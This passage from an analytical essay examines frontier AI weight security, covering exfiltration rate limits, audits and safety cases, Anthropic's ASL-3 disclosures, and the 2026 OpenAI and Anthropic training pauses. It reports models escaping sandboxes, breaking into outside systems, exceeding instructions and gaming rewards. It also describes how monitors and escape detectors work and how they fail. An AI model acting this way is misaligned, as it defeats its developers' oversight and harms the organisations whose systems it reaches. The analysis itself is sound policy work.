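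Google DeepMind sets the same level, but the Task Force has the better argument about how much a state would want such a model. One explanation for the lower level is that nobody can yet provide SL5, but that doesn't make SL4 adequate. It is a reason to doubt whether developers can protect the model.

Anthropic leaves room to ask for more or less than SL4. The level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, since members of the regime would not need to guard against theft by one another. An international agreement could therefore lower the security that a model needs, even if developers' defenses stayed the same.

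### An example: limiting how fast data can leave

Hardware that limits the rate of outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights but cannot prevent it on its own. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy them over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second in about 27 minutes. If the hardware allowed only 10 megabits a second, copying them would take about 18.5 days.

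A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave gives the company time to notice a theft. Even a thief who controls every computer inside cannot send data any faster. But the limit only delays a thief who goes undetected, and Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files for almost a year without being caught. An undetected theft would be pointless only if the transfer took longer than the model's lead over freely available models. If that lead is four months, the limit would have to be about 1.5 megabits a second.

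A thief can also shorten the transfer. Storing each weight at half the precision halves the file and cuts the transfer from 18.5 days to just over nine, though the model usually loses some quality. If 100 sites each hold a copy and each allow 10 megabits a second, a thief with access to all of them can take a different hundredth of the original file from each and finish in less than four and a half hours. The company therefore has to set the limit for all its copies together.

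The same limit applies to legitimate output. Models produce text in tokens, which are fragments of words of about four bytes each. At 10 megabits a second, about 310,000 tokens can leave every second, enough to serve about 6,000 people at 50 tokens a second each. That is plenty for a research team but far too little for a product with millions of users.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some called it incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. They may have had different uses in mind. Thiergart and colleagues propose reducing the traffic by processing output inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only the answer. They also note that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

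A limit on how fast data can leave a network doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. It also does little to protect know-how, because a gigabyte of code and documents would take 13 minutes to send even at the slow rate. It doesn't contain a model that is attacking an outside computer either, since the commands may amount to a few thousand bytes.

### A list of controls or an argument

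A developer can define adequate security as a list of controls or as a convincing argument that a given attacker is unlikely to succeed. Anthropic published lists of controls in 2023 and began replacing them with required outcomes in October 2024. In 2026 it called lists for future models "overly rigid" and asked for strong arguments about risk instead.

A list's main advantage is that someone else can check it. Two companies that follow the same list are easier to compare, and a security team can order slow items, such as specialised hardware, years ahead. RAND observed that under flexible frameworks, companies can arrive at "wildly different conceptions" of what strong security requires. Such differences may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but stolen weights could harm people outside it. Anthropic concedes that its own approach has this weakness, because developers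 may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

The case for asking companies to argue that their security is adequate, rather than to follow a list of measures, is that thieves look for whatever the list leaves out. Lists also go out of date as attackers improve, and they may prevent a company from using a better defence than the one listed. For these reasons, RAND called its own security levels neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

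For example, if a list requires only "a hardware limit on outgoing data", a developer can comply by setting a limit of 10 gigabits a second, which allows the theft to finish within half an hour. To argue that the limit is adequate, the developer would have to state the size of the model, the number of copies and how quickly staff would notice a theft. But it could still rely on optimistic guesses, for instance that its staff would notice within a day.

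The choice between a list of controls and an argument that security is adequate also determines when a pause ends. A pause based on a list ends when the last control is working, while one based on an argument ends when someone accepts the argument. If that person runs the company, commercial pressure may lead them to accept it sooner. The most sensible approach is to specify which attacker the security must stop, require a minimum list of controls, and then require an argument about the remaining gaps. Someone must still show that the controls work.

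### Containing the model

RAND designed its security levels to prevent theft, and a developer that meets them can still fail to contain a model. In 2023, Anthropic expected that even simple measures would probably stop an ASL-3 model from stealing its own weights, and it did not consider such a model itself a threat to containment. Less than three years later, models escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

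Thiergart and colleagues treat a model with harmful goals as a kind of insider. They expect most defences against states to work against such a model too, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for it. Unlike a foreign agency, whose skill doesn't depend on the developer's work, the model becomes a more capable adversary with each successful training run, so containment that worked for one model may not work for the next.

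Containment first requires isolation. A model should run code on machines that hold nothing valuable and that staff can wipe after each task. In the SL5 draft, a model's weights stay in the enclave but its experiments run in confined environments outside, so anything that goes wrong in an experiment happens away from the weights.

The machines also need restricted networks. Engineers can block every connection by default and open only the ones that a task needs. This is safer than blocking only a list of dangerous destinations, because a capable model may find one that nobody thought of. An allowed connection can still lead to the internet through the service at the other end, so engineers have to check what each service can reach.

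Finally, a model should have few standing permissions, meaning access rights that remain valid whether or not it needs them. If a model needs to read one database for an hour, a password that opens only that database and expires after the hour limits what a misbehaving model, or an intruder who takes over its session, can do. An administrator password that never expires would give either of them access to the whole system.

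These restrictions make models less useful. A model without an internet connection cannot research a question online, and an automated experiment slows down if an engineer has to approve each permission. Developers therefore have a reason to loosen the restrictions just as their models become capable enough to do more work alone. In its 2023 sketch for ASL-4, Anthropic also proposed automated monitoring of all use for attempts to cause harm, steal weights or alter training runs, with alarms that trigger a shutdown. The system would have to act before the model could do damage, and Anthropic wanted testers to confirm that it would by deliberately attacking its systems.

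## How a developer could show that the standard is met

Meeting a security standard means that certain attackers would fail if they tried to steal the developer's model. The developer can easily show an inspector its locks, logs and approval rules, but it is much harder to show that a capable thief could not get around them, or that no thief already has.

### Why the claim is hard to prove

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place and working, so the company may not notice the theft. A record of no known thefts is therefore evidence of good security only to the extent that the company would have detected a theft.

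Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that someone will steal a company's model this year, and the year passes without an alarm. (The figures are invented.) If the company would have noticed nine thefts in ten, the chance that one happened falls to about 2 percent. If it would have noticed half of them, the chance is 11 percent. If it would have noticed only one in ten, the chance is still 18 percent, so the lack of an alarm is almost no evidence that the model wasn't stolen.

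A company can estimate what share of thefts it would notice by staging some. If its testers stage ten thefts and the security staff catch all ten, the true detection rate is probably above 74 percent, because a team with that rate would catch ten in a row only about one time in twenty. But the estimate holds only for thieves who use the same methods as the testers.

Publishing the evidence can also help attackers. A thief who knows what rate of outgoing traffic sets off an alarm can copy the weights at a rate just below it. Anthropic (2026) gives this kind of risk as one reason for redacting the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a sensitive defence or an embarrassing weakness. A company could more safely report how many staged thefts its staff caught, and which kinds of attacker the testers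 imitated, without describing any of its controls.

### Audits and test attacks

In an audit of controls, an auditor checks whether the promised measures exist and whether staff follow them. Audits are better at finding widespread neglect than a rare exception that a thief could exploit. Suppose staff grant 1,000 requests for access to the weights in a year, and 20 of those requests lack the required second approval. An auditor who examines 25 requests at random has about a 60 percent chance of finding none of the 20.

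Auditors also rely on the company's records, which can be misleading. If an intern was using Linwei Ding's badge for him, as prosecutors alleged, an auditor who compared Google's door records with its attendance rules would have found no problem.

Many companies hold audit-based certificates, such as ISO 27001. These are reasonable evidence that a company manages its security in an organised way, but they do not establish that a particular attacker would fail.

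A penetration test addresses that question more directly, because the company hires specialists to try to break in. A successful break-in proves that the system has a vulnerability, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret. The specialists may have had two weeks and a list of systems they were not allowed to touch, while a foreign agency can take years and bribe an employee. The result can also become outdated as attackers' tools improve. Hacktron's researchers found no way into OpenAI on their first attempt, but a newer model succeeded a day later.

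In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected to use both methods. Auditors would sample its controls to see whether they worked in practice, and well-known experts would regularly carry out broad, independent test attacks. Breadth is important because a real thief could use any route. However, the policy required Anthropic only to develop plans for such audits and to share the findings with its own management.

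### Searching for past break-ins

Security staff can also search old records for intrusions that set off no alarm. Decoys make this easier, and in October 2024 Anthropic planned to place fake model weights on its systems. No employee has a legitimate reason to open such a file, so anyone who opens one deserves investigation.

A search of this kind can uncover serious failures. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began to review transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found several incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had acted outside the test. These were failures of containment, but Anthropic reported that the test machines had no access to its sensitive internal systems.

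The search also showed how long such a failure can go unnoticed. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the first incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic had transcripts of what the models did, whereas a competent thief would try to delete or avoid the records. A search that finds no theft is therefore weaker evidence than a search of complete transcripts.

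### Safety cases and outside reviewers

A safety case combines such evidence into an argument. For weight security, the main claim might be that a criminal group is very unlikely to copy the weights before staff can stop it. To support this claim, the developer would have to show that it knows where every copy is, that it has found the plausible routes to each one, that the controls on those routes work, and that an alarm would sound early enough. Audits help show that the controls work, and staged thefts help show whether the alarm would sound in time. Setting out the argument in steps also lets a reader see when one is missing, for example because nobody has counted the copies.

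A well-organised argument can still be wrong, because the developer chooses which routes of attack to discuss and a reader may not notice that one is missing. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to write a report making "an affirmative case" that it had met the ASL-3 standard. Its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy then decided whether the case was good enough. They could consult outside experts before deciding but did not have to. They had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, and to approve the safeguards again at least once a year.

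Outside reviewers have less reason than the developer to want a favourable answer. They can check the reasoning in the developer's report by reading it, but to check its facts they need to inspect systems, interview staff and see the results of test attacks.

Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures. Such a review could catch lapses like the one Anthropic reported in October 2024, when it said it had finished a round of capability tests three days late. But the review covers only procedures, so Anthropic could pass it even if its model were badly protected.

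### What Anthropic disclosed about ASL-3

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not established that the model needed them, but noted at the time that, under its policy, uncertainty about the need was sufficient reason to activate them.

In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wrote that it had added more than 100 security controls, and singled out four:

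- It limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It called these limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time.
- An employee who wanted access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expired automatically.
- Staff devices could run only approved software, which blocks the less sophisticated kinds of malware.
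- Changes to the most sensitive code needed extra review and a cryptographic signature. Claude helped to review routine changes.

The company also described more familiar measures, including encryption, separated networks, automated alerts and decoys. It required the outside firms that host its models to have equivalent controls. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related jobs, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range it had thought necessary. That figure measures effort, which may go into the wrong defences.

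Outsiders did some of the checking. Auditors examined the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic did not name the auditors or publish their findings. A design audit can show that the planned controls make sense, but not that anyone follows them. Anthropic also held four security certifications and used penetration testers and a bug bounty programme, which pays people to report flaws.

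Anthropic also kept most of the individual controls and the results of the test attacks private. It acknowledged that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Large companies always have some exceptions, but the risk depends on how many there are and, even more, on whether the exempt accounts or devices can read the weights.

Anthropic disclosed more about its safeguards against misuse than about its security. It said it believed the safeguards met the standard, and it published a separate report on whether they were sufficient. Its discussion of security contains no such statement and mentions no such report, although activating the standard implies that Anthropic thought its security met it. One reason for the difference is that anyone with an account can test a product's filters, so there is less to gain from keeping them secret.

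These disclosures are good evidence that Anthropic did a lot of sensible work, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether a criminal group could have stolen Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that it was not claiming "total assurance".

### The employees that version 2.2 left out

Just eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

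Anthropic used "sophisticated" in an unusual sense, for any insider who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard did not require the company to be highly protected against theft by these insiders, such as an engineer who worked with the model every day. It did require that protection against "basic" insiders, such as a receptionist, who had no access and could not request it.

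Anthropic called this a minor revision. On biological weapons, it relied on its argument that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to widespread misuse. The other danger ASL-3 security was meant to address was a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic worried mostly that such a model might sabotage the company from within, which it could do without anyone stealing the weights.

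Critics replied that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before having to meet it. One suspected that the protections Anthropic had ready satisfied the new standard but not the old one, because it would otherwise have had little reason to make the change that week. The same critic conceded that there could be an innocent explanation, such as Anthropic having met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. Nobody outside the company could tell which explanation was correct.

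The critics also disputed the substance:

- Anthropic did not disclose how many employees could request access. If most of its technical staff could, the exclusion was a large one.
- Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that is not protected against its engineers may not be protected against anyone who hijacks an engineer's account.
- Employees can judge their company's security by asking themselves how they would steal the weights. That test loses much of its force if the standard does not cover them.
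- Someone might steal the model for commercial reasons and let it spread to people who want weapons. A careless or hostile rival could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

Anthropic's two-person rule partly answers the valid objection about hijacked accounts, because a thief who controls one engineer's account still needs a second person to approve the request. The rule also hinders a dishonest engineer, so Anthropic was using a control against insiders it had just excluded. The rule would fail if two employees worked together, or if the second person approved requests without reading them.

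Anthropic's argument about sabotage is weaker. Even if sabotage is the main danger from a model that can do research, theft is another, because the thief could also use the model for research. The critic who suspected a breach still did not think slightly weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was very dangerous in itself, and thought other companies had promised less.

The timing did more damage than the change itself, because a company's declaration that it has met a standard is less convincing if it can change the standard the week before. Anthropic did record the change and its reasons in a public changelog, and critics would have had much less information without it.

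There is similar uncertainty about the cloud companies whose machines hold the weights. Version 2.2 requires Anthropic to document how models held there meet the standard. One Anthropic employee believed the company was highly protected even against partners' staff who had physical access to the machines but no authority to use the weights. The employee admitted not knowing all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

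### The Risk Reports of 2026

Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each one, it must describe the protections in place, discuss how well they work and assess the remaining risk. If it later departs from the practices it described, it must say so, usually in the next report. Regular reports are better than a single announcement because readers can compare each one with the last.

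The public gets little to compare on weight security. The public version of the February 2026 report is more than 100 pages long, and Anthropic devoted about two of them to the subject, giving an overview and a list of notable controls. It redacted the entire preceding appendix.

In the report of 14 August, Anthropic also disclosed that it had let contractors exchange 133 million messages with its models over eleven months without bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The personal blog rud.is (2026) noted that offline monitoring, which checks activity after the event, still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computer clusters.

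The missing filters weakened protection against misuse but did not expose any weights. The lapse still illustrates why a list of controls is not enough, since Anthropic had made such filters central to its ASL-3 protections and then went without them in one part of its business for most of a year. It also counts in favour of the Risk Reports, because outsiders would have struggled to discover it.

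### Goals met, delayed and partly met

The Roadmap sets out what Anthropic intends to improve. Anthropic describes its goals as "not hard commitments" but public targets against which it will grade itself. The security goals and their results up to 19 October 2026 were as follows:

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security | 1 April 2026 | Met; Anthropic began two |
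| Plan a model of a highly secure research environment, with components, costs and timelines | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced a model's output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
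| Complete "a strong majority" of a list of major security improvements | 1 July 2027 | In progress |

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the earlier wording, so readers can compare these results with what the company first set out to do. The model research environment was supposed to include isolated networks and matching physical security. In May, Anthropic postponed the planning to work on the general improvements first, and it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to test how much such networks would slow its staff down and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had mostly left out the physical controls.

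Anthropic's prototype for checking outputs is meant to detect tampering by revealing when an output came from the wrong weights. An attacker who secretly replaced or altered a model could use it to sabotage the company's work. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the text its models produce inside the company, which exposed one rare, harmless fault.

The broadest goal is the hardest to judge. Anthropic notes that security depends on the weakest link, but it could complete a strong majority of its list without fixing that link. In October it added the physical security of data centres to this goal, as it was building more of its own.

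Anthropic set a much clearer test for its filters against biological weapons. It wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as the outsiders in its bug bounty. Anthropic ran its automated system on eight questions from the bounty against each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 cases and tied it in the other. Anthropic graded this test too, but the result is specific enough for someone to try to reproduce. The Roadmap has no similar target for theft, but one might measure how often a skilled team can steal a dummy copy of the weights undetected.

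### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it is past the threshold for automated research, for instance because it has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, though Anthropic may keep that review private.

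The August report probably did not meet the first condition. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research, but that the company did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Under the rule, a model can therefore be dangerous enough to need ASL-3 security while the published account of that security is almost blank and no outsider has to read the rest.

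When a review takes place, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff, and the Trust must approve them. They receive a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may publish any criticism they like, as long as they protect confidential information.

The rules suit security less well. Anthropic asks for reviewers with experience of testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and does not mention experience of defending computer systems. Reviewers can ask questions about the report, but the policy gives them no right to inspect servers or attempt a theft. They could find that Anthropic's argument is weak, but they would have to take the company's word for most of the facts.

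At least 200 employees also see the complete report and can object if the public version is misleading. This check is useful but not independent, since the developer pays them. The critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticizes Anthropic for promising to make a good argument and then deciding for itself what counts as one.

### How outsiders have rated developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the most detailed rating, scores what companies have written against criteria drawn from practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance. It gives 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, and publishes the quotations and reasoning behind each so that others can check them. The median company scored 18 percent. The "peer ceiling", based on the highest scores any company achieved across the criteria, was 54 percent.

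Companies could therefore improve a good deal just by copying one another's best practices. But the scores cover safety frameworks in general, and a company may have excellent security engineers despite a vague framework, or may ignore a detailed one. Thiergart's estimate that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3 is about real defences, but it is an informed guess about the industry and doesn't rate individual companies.

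Reviewers learn more when a company gives them inside access. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in a review of OpenAI. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would see more of its models and internal information than outside testers usually do. It has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support this kind of access, including who should pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

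## The security pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work over security, mainly reinforcement learning (RL) runs and tests in which models use tools, and continued other work. Their models had got into outside computers during tests, and one OpenAI model had become so good at hacking that the company wanted stronger protections before continuing. Neither company had reported a theft of model weights, although the argument for pausing over weak security is mostly about theft.

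### OpenAI's halts in July and August

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. It had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters, the linked computers it uses for experiments, for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly. It then went through the jobs one by one, letting some resume under new controls and changing others first, so the halt has no single end date. OpenAI also deactivated one of the models involved, an unreleased model it had not named (Fortune, 2026).

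The next halt followed a test of OpenAI's upcoming model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. It stopped all internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security requirements. These included extra protection and encryption for the weights, so the halt was partly about preventing theft, although OpenAI mostly described measures to contain and monitor the model.

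Astra work that met the requirements could continue. On 18 August, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of Astra jobs to environments that met them, and it was moving safety and alignment work first.

According to the same announcement, OpenAI had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. The pause seems to have ended before the public heard of it. As tbreak pointed out, customers would not have noticed, because the models already in service kept running.

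OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. It wanted to do smaller runs first, to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. On 28 August it let the large run go ahead under new safety and security requirements, but still held back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI called the large run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether the company interrupted the run or postponed it.

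Some of OpenAI's evidence about behaviour came from a test modelled on the July attack. OpenAI gave models hacking exercises so hard that they might attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack, tried this in 56 percent of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried it. The result is encouraging, but the large run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, which might behave differently after more training.

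### What the new requirements cost

Besides the stricter isolation and network limits it announced in August, OpenAI now monitors far more of its research. Before July, it mainly monitored coding agents used inside the company and frontier RL runs. Since August, it has required monitoring for all RL training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also monitors any use of Astra with tools.

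The monitoring starts with fast detectors that check the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. When an alert is in the most serious category, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to stop the job.

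OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between jobs. (Inference is the computing a model does to produce its output.) Constantin overstated this as a fifth of the machine, because an RL run also uses compute to adjust the weights, and that part needs no such monitoring. In a hypothetical run that used 60 percent of its compute for inference, the monitoring would add 12 percent to the run's total compute.

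The investigation was fairly cheap by comparison. Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI has written of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a total.

Anthropic's older estimate was that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that stopped all work for two weeks would miss an increase of about 15 percent. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so it presumably missed less, unless the rest depended on the part it stopped.

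### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model in RL training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline, and sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that one of them was "What is the capital of France". A human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

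The August changes had therefore helped OpenAI detect a problem quickly, but it still could not end the run promptly. In July, it had no monitoring on the model that escaped. In September, it knew almost at once that something was wrong, but its own rule for the most serious alerts allowed staff half an hour to respond.

OpenAI responded by halting training with tools, evaluations, and internal use of its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model that had escaped. Headlines about a pause in training its latest models were roughly accurate but omitted the halt to internal use, which matters more for containment.

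Reports conflict on the date of the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but the other evidence points to 20 September:

- TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) takes that date from OpenAI's incident report.
- Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, placed the escape "just last weekend" on 26 September, and the 20th was a Sunday.
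- Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began according to The Tribune. Counting from 2 September would give 29 days.

NDTV's date has probably lost a zero.

Reports also differ on the cause. OpenAI said it paused training because of the escape on 20 September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, an agent took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI disclosed those incidents on 25 September, a few hours before the news of the pause, which may explain why the article connected the two.

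OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". To test its defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. In some cases they succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

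The company added that the agents had not found a route to the internet that a model could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This claim is more modest than saying no route exists, and more believable. The ban on internet access remained in place after the pause ended, and OpenAI was still defending it in mid-November.

On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI published its proposal to require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Under such a rule, a developer would have to argue in advance that it could detect an escape and stop the run in time. Rehearsing a shutdown is the obvious way to show that it could stop the run, and a rehearsal might have exposed the fault that delayed OpenAI by two hours. OpenAI resumed training three days after publishing the proposal. It justified the restart by citing its tests, repairs and improved shutdown systems,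 all of which could go into a safety case.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's pauses also followed incidents during tests. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained access to three real organisations' systems while another company's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. In both cases the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, which evaluators turn off to measure what a model can do.

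Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company halted outside organisations' cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly halted its own. The company also suspended higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Each RL environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a rule for scoring the result, so a developer can remove the dangerous environments and keep training on the others.

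During the pause, Anthropic built a detector that recognises when a model is trying to leave its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It adapted a version for training, because a model that loses reward whenever a detector catches it might learn to avoid the detector. It also searched the records of recent internal tests and found that models had exploited several mistakes in how staff had set up the environments, but found no case in which this had compromised an outside system.

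By the end of August, both kinds of cyber test were running again. Outside testers had to agree to use closed environments and check them before each test, tell the model exactly what was off limits, and monitor it live. They also had to confirm that each exercise could be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for another way to complete it. Most RL training had also resumed, but some high-risk environments were still on hold, either for human review or for an improved detector.

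Improving a sandbox does not make a model less likely to try to break out of it. Anthropic suspected that this tendency came partly from flawed RL environments, because a model that can earn rewards by cheating learns to cheat. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to succeed at its task. The same model before this training behaved better, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

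The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the summer's incidents. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A developer that resumes training after strengthening its sandboxes is therefore relying on them to contain a model whose inclinations it may have misjudged.

Anthropic had interrupted its training earlier in the year over the same problem. In February it discarded three days of RL training for Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10 percent of those it was using, and returned those environments to use only after fixing them. It made these interruptions for alignment rather than security, but if Anthropic's suspicion is right, they may have made later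 escapes less likely.

### A security drive that left training running

In early April, Anthropic concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Mythos had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using far more autonomous agents than before. In its largest security effort of the year, the company stopped work on most new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from pretraining and RL to safeguards and security, but the effort did not include a pause in training.

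Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other things, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that held weights and made its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default.

This is the closest either company came in 2026 to the situation in the original argument, where a model is worth stealing before its developer can protect it well. Anthropic's first policy would have made it stop training if it lacked the required security. In 2026 the company gave up product work instead. That may have been the better choice, since security work can go faster with more engineers but not with idle chips. But during this work, Anthropic kept adding to what a thief could take. Moving researchers off pretraining and RL may have slowed this, though Anthropic did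 not say by how much.

### The pauses compared

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | What reopened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tool-using work, July | Attack on Hugging Face | Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Other research | Varied by job | New controls on each job |
| OpenAI, Astra, from 7 August | Possible Critical cyber ability | Astra work below the new security requirements | Astra work that met them | Many jobs still waiting on 18 August | Moving each job to a more secure environment |
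| OpenAI, RL training, summer | Hugging Face attack; concern about Astra | RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Some research; models in service | Two weeks | Stronger environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | As above | One planned frontier run | Smaller runs and tests | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, September | Research model reached the internet | Tool-using training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Models in service | 20 September to 1 October | Break-out tests, repairs and a ban on internet access |
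| Anthropic, cyber tests | Incidents reported on 30 July and 4 August | Outside tests of unreleased models; internal ones briefly | Other work | Over by 31 August | Layered protections and rules for testers |
| Anthropic, RL training | As above | Higher-risk RL environments | Other RL training | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A detector and manual reviews |

### Which pauses did a written rule require?

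Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow its work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. Fortune wrote that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical threshold. Both reports are broadly right about the halt on 7 August, though OpenAI did not follow the framework's wording exactly.

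OpenAI paused earlier than the framework required. The framework requires a halt when a model reaches Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule this out. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. The pause was also narrower than the framework's wording, which refers to halting "further development", because OpenAI let some Astra training continue.

OpenAI could answer that it met its promise to halt by announcing stricter controls the same day, and that only its separate duty to have adequate safeguards during development still applied. That duty would explain why it stopped only the work that lacked them.

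The July halt and most of the two-week RL pause were discretionary. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, so its promise to halt at Critical did not cover the model. In September, OpenAI described the RL pause as carrying out its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. That commitment has no threshold, and OpenAI decides when it applies.

The September pause is harder to classify. OpenAI had by then rated Astra Critical, so it had to protect the model adequately during development. A model escaped its training environment and a run failed to stop, which suggests that the protection was inadequate. But the model that escaped was not Astra, and OpenAI made the restart depend on its own confidence rather than on any clause.

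No clause required Anthropic's pauses. In February the company had withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause, and the old rule would probably not have applied anyway. It covered missing protections against theft and misuse, whereas these incidents happened in other organisations' test environments with the cyber safeguards deliberately turned off.

### Proof that security can stop training, or repairs after the damage?

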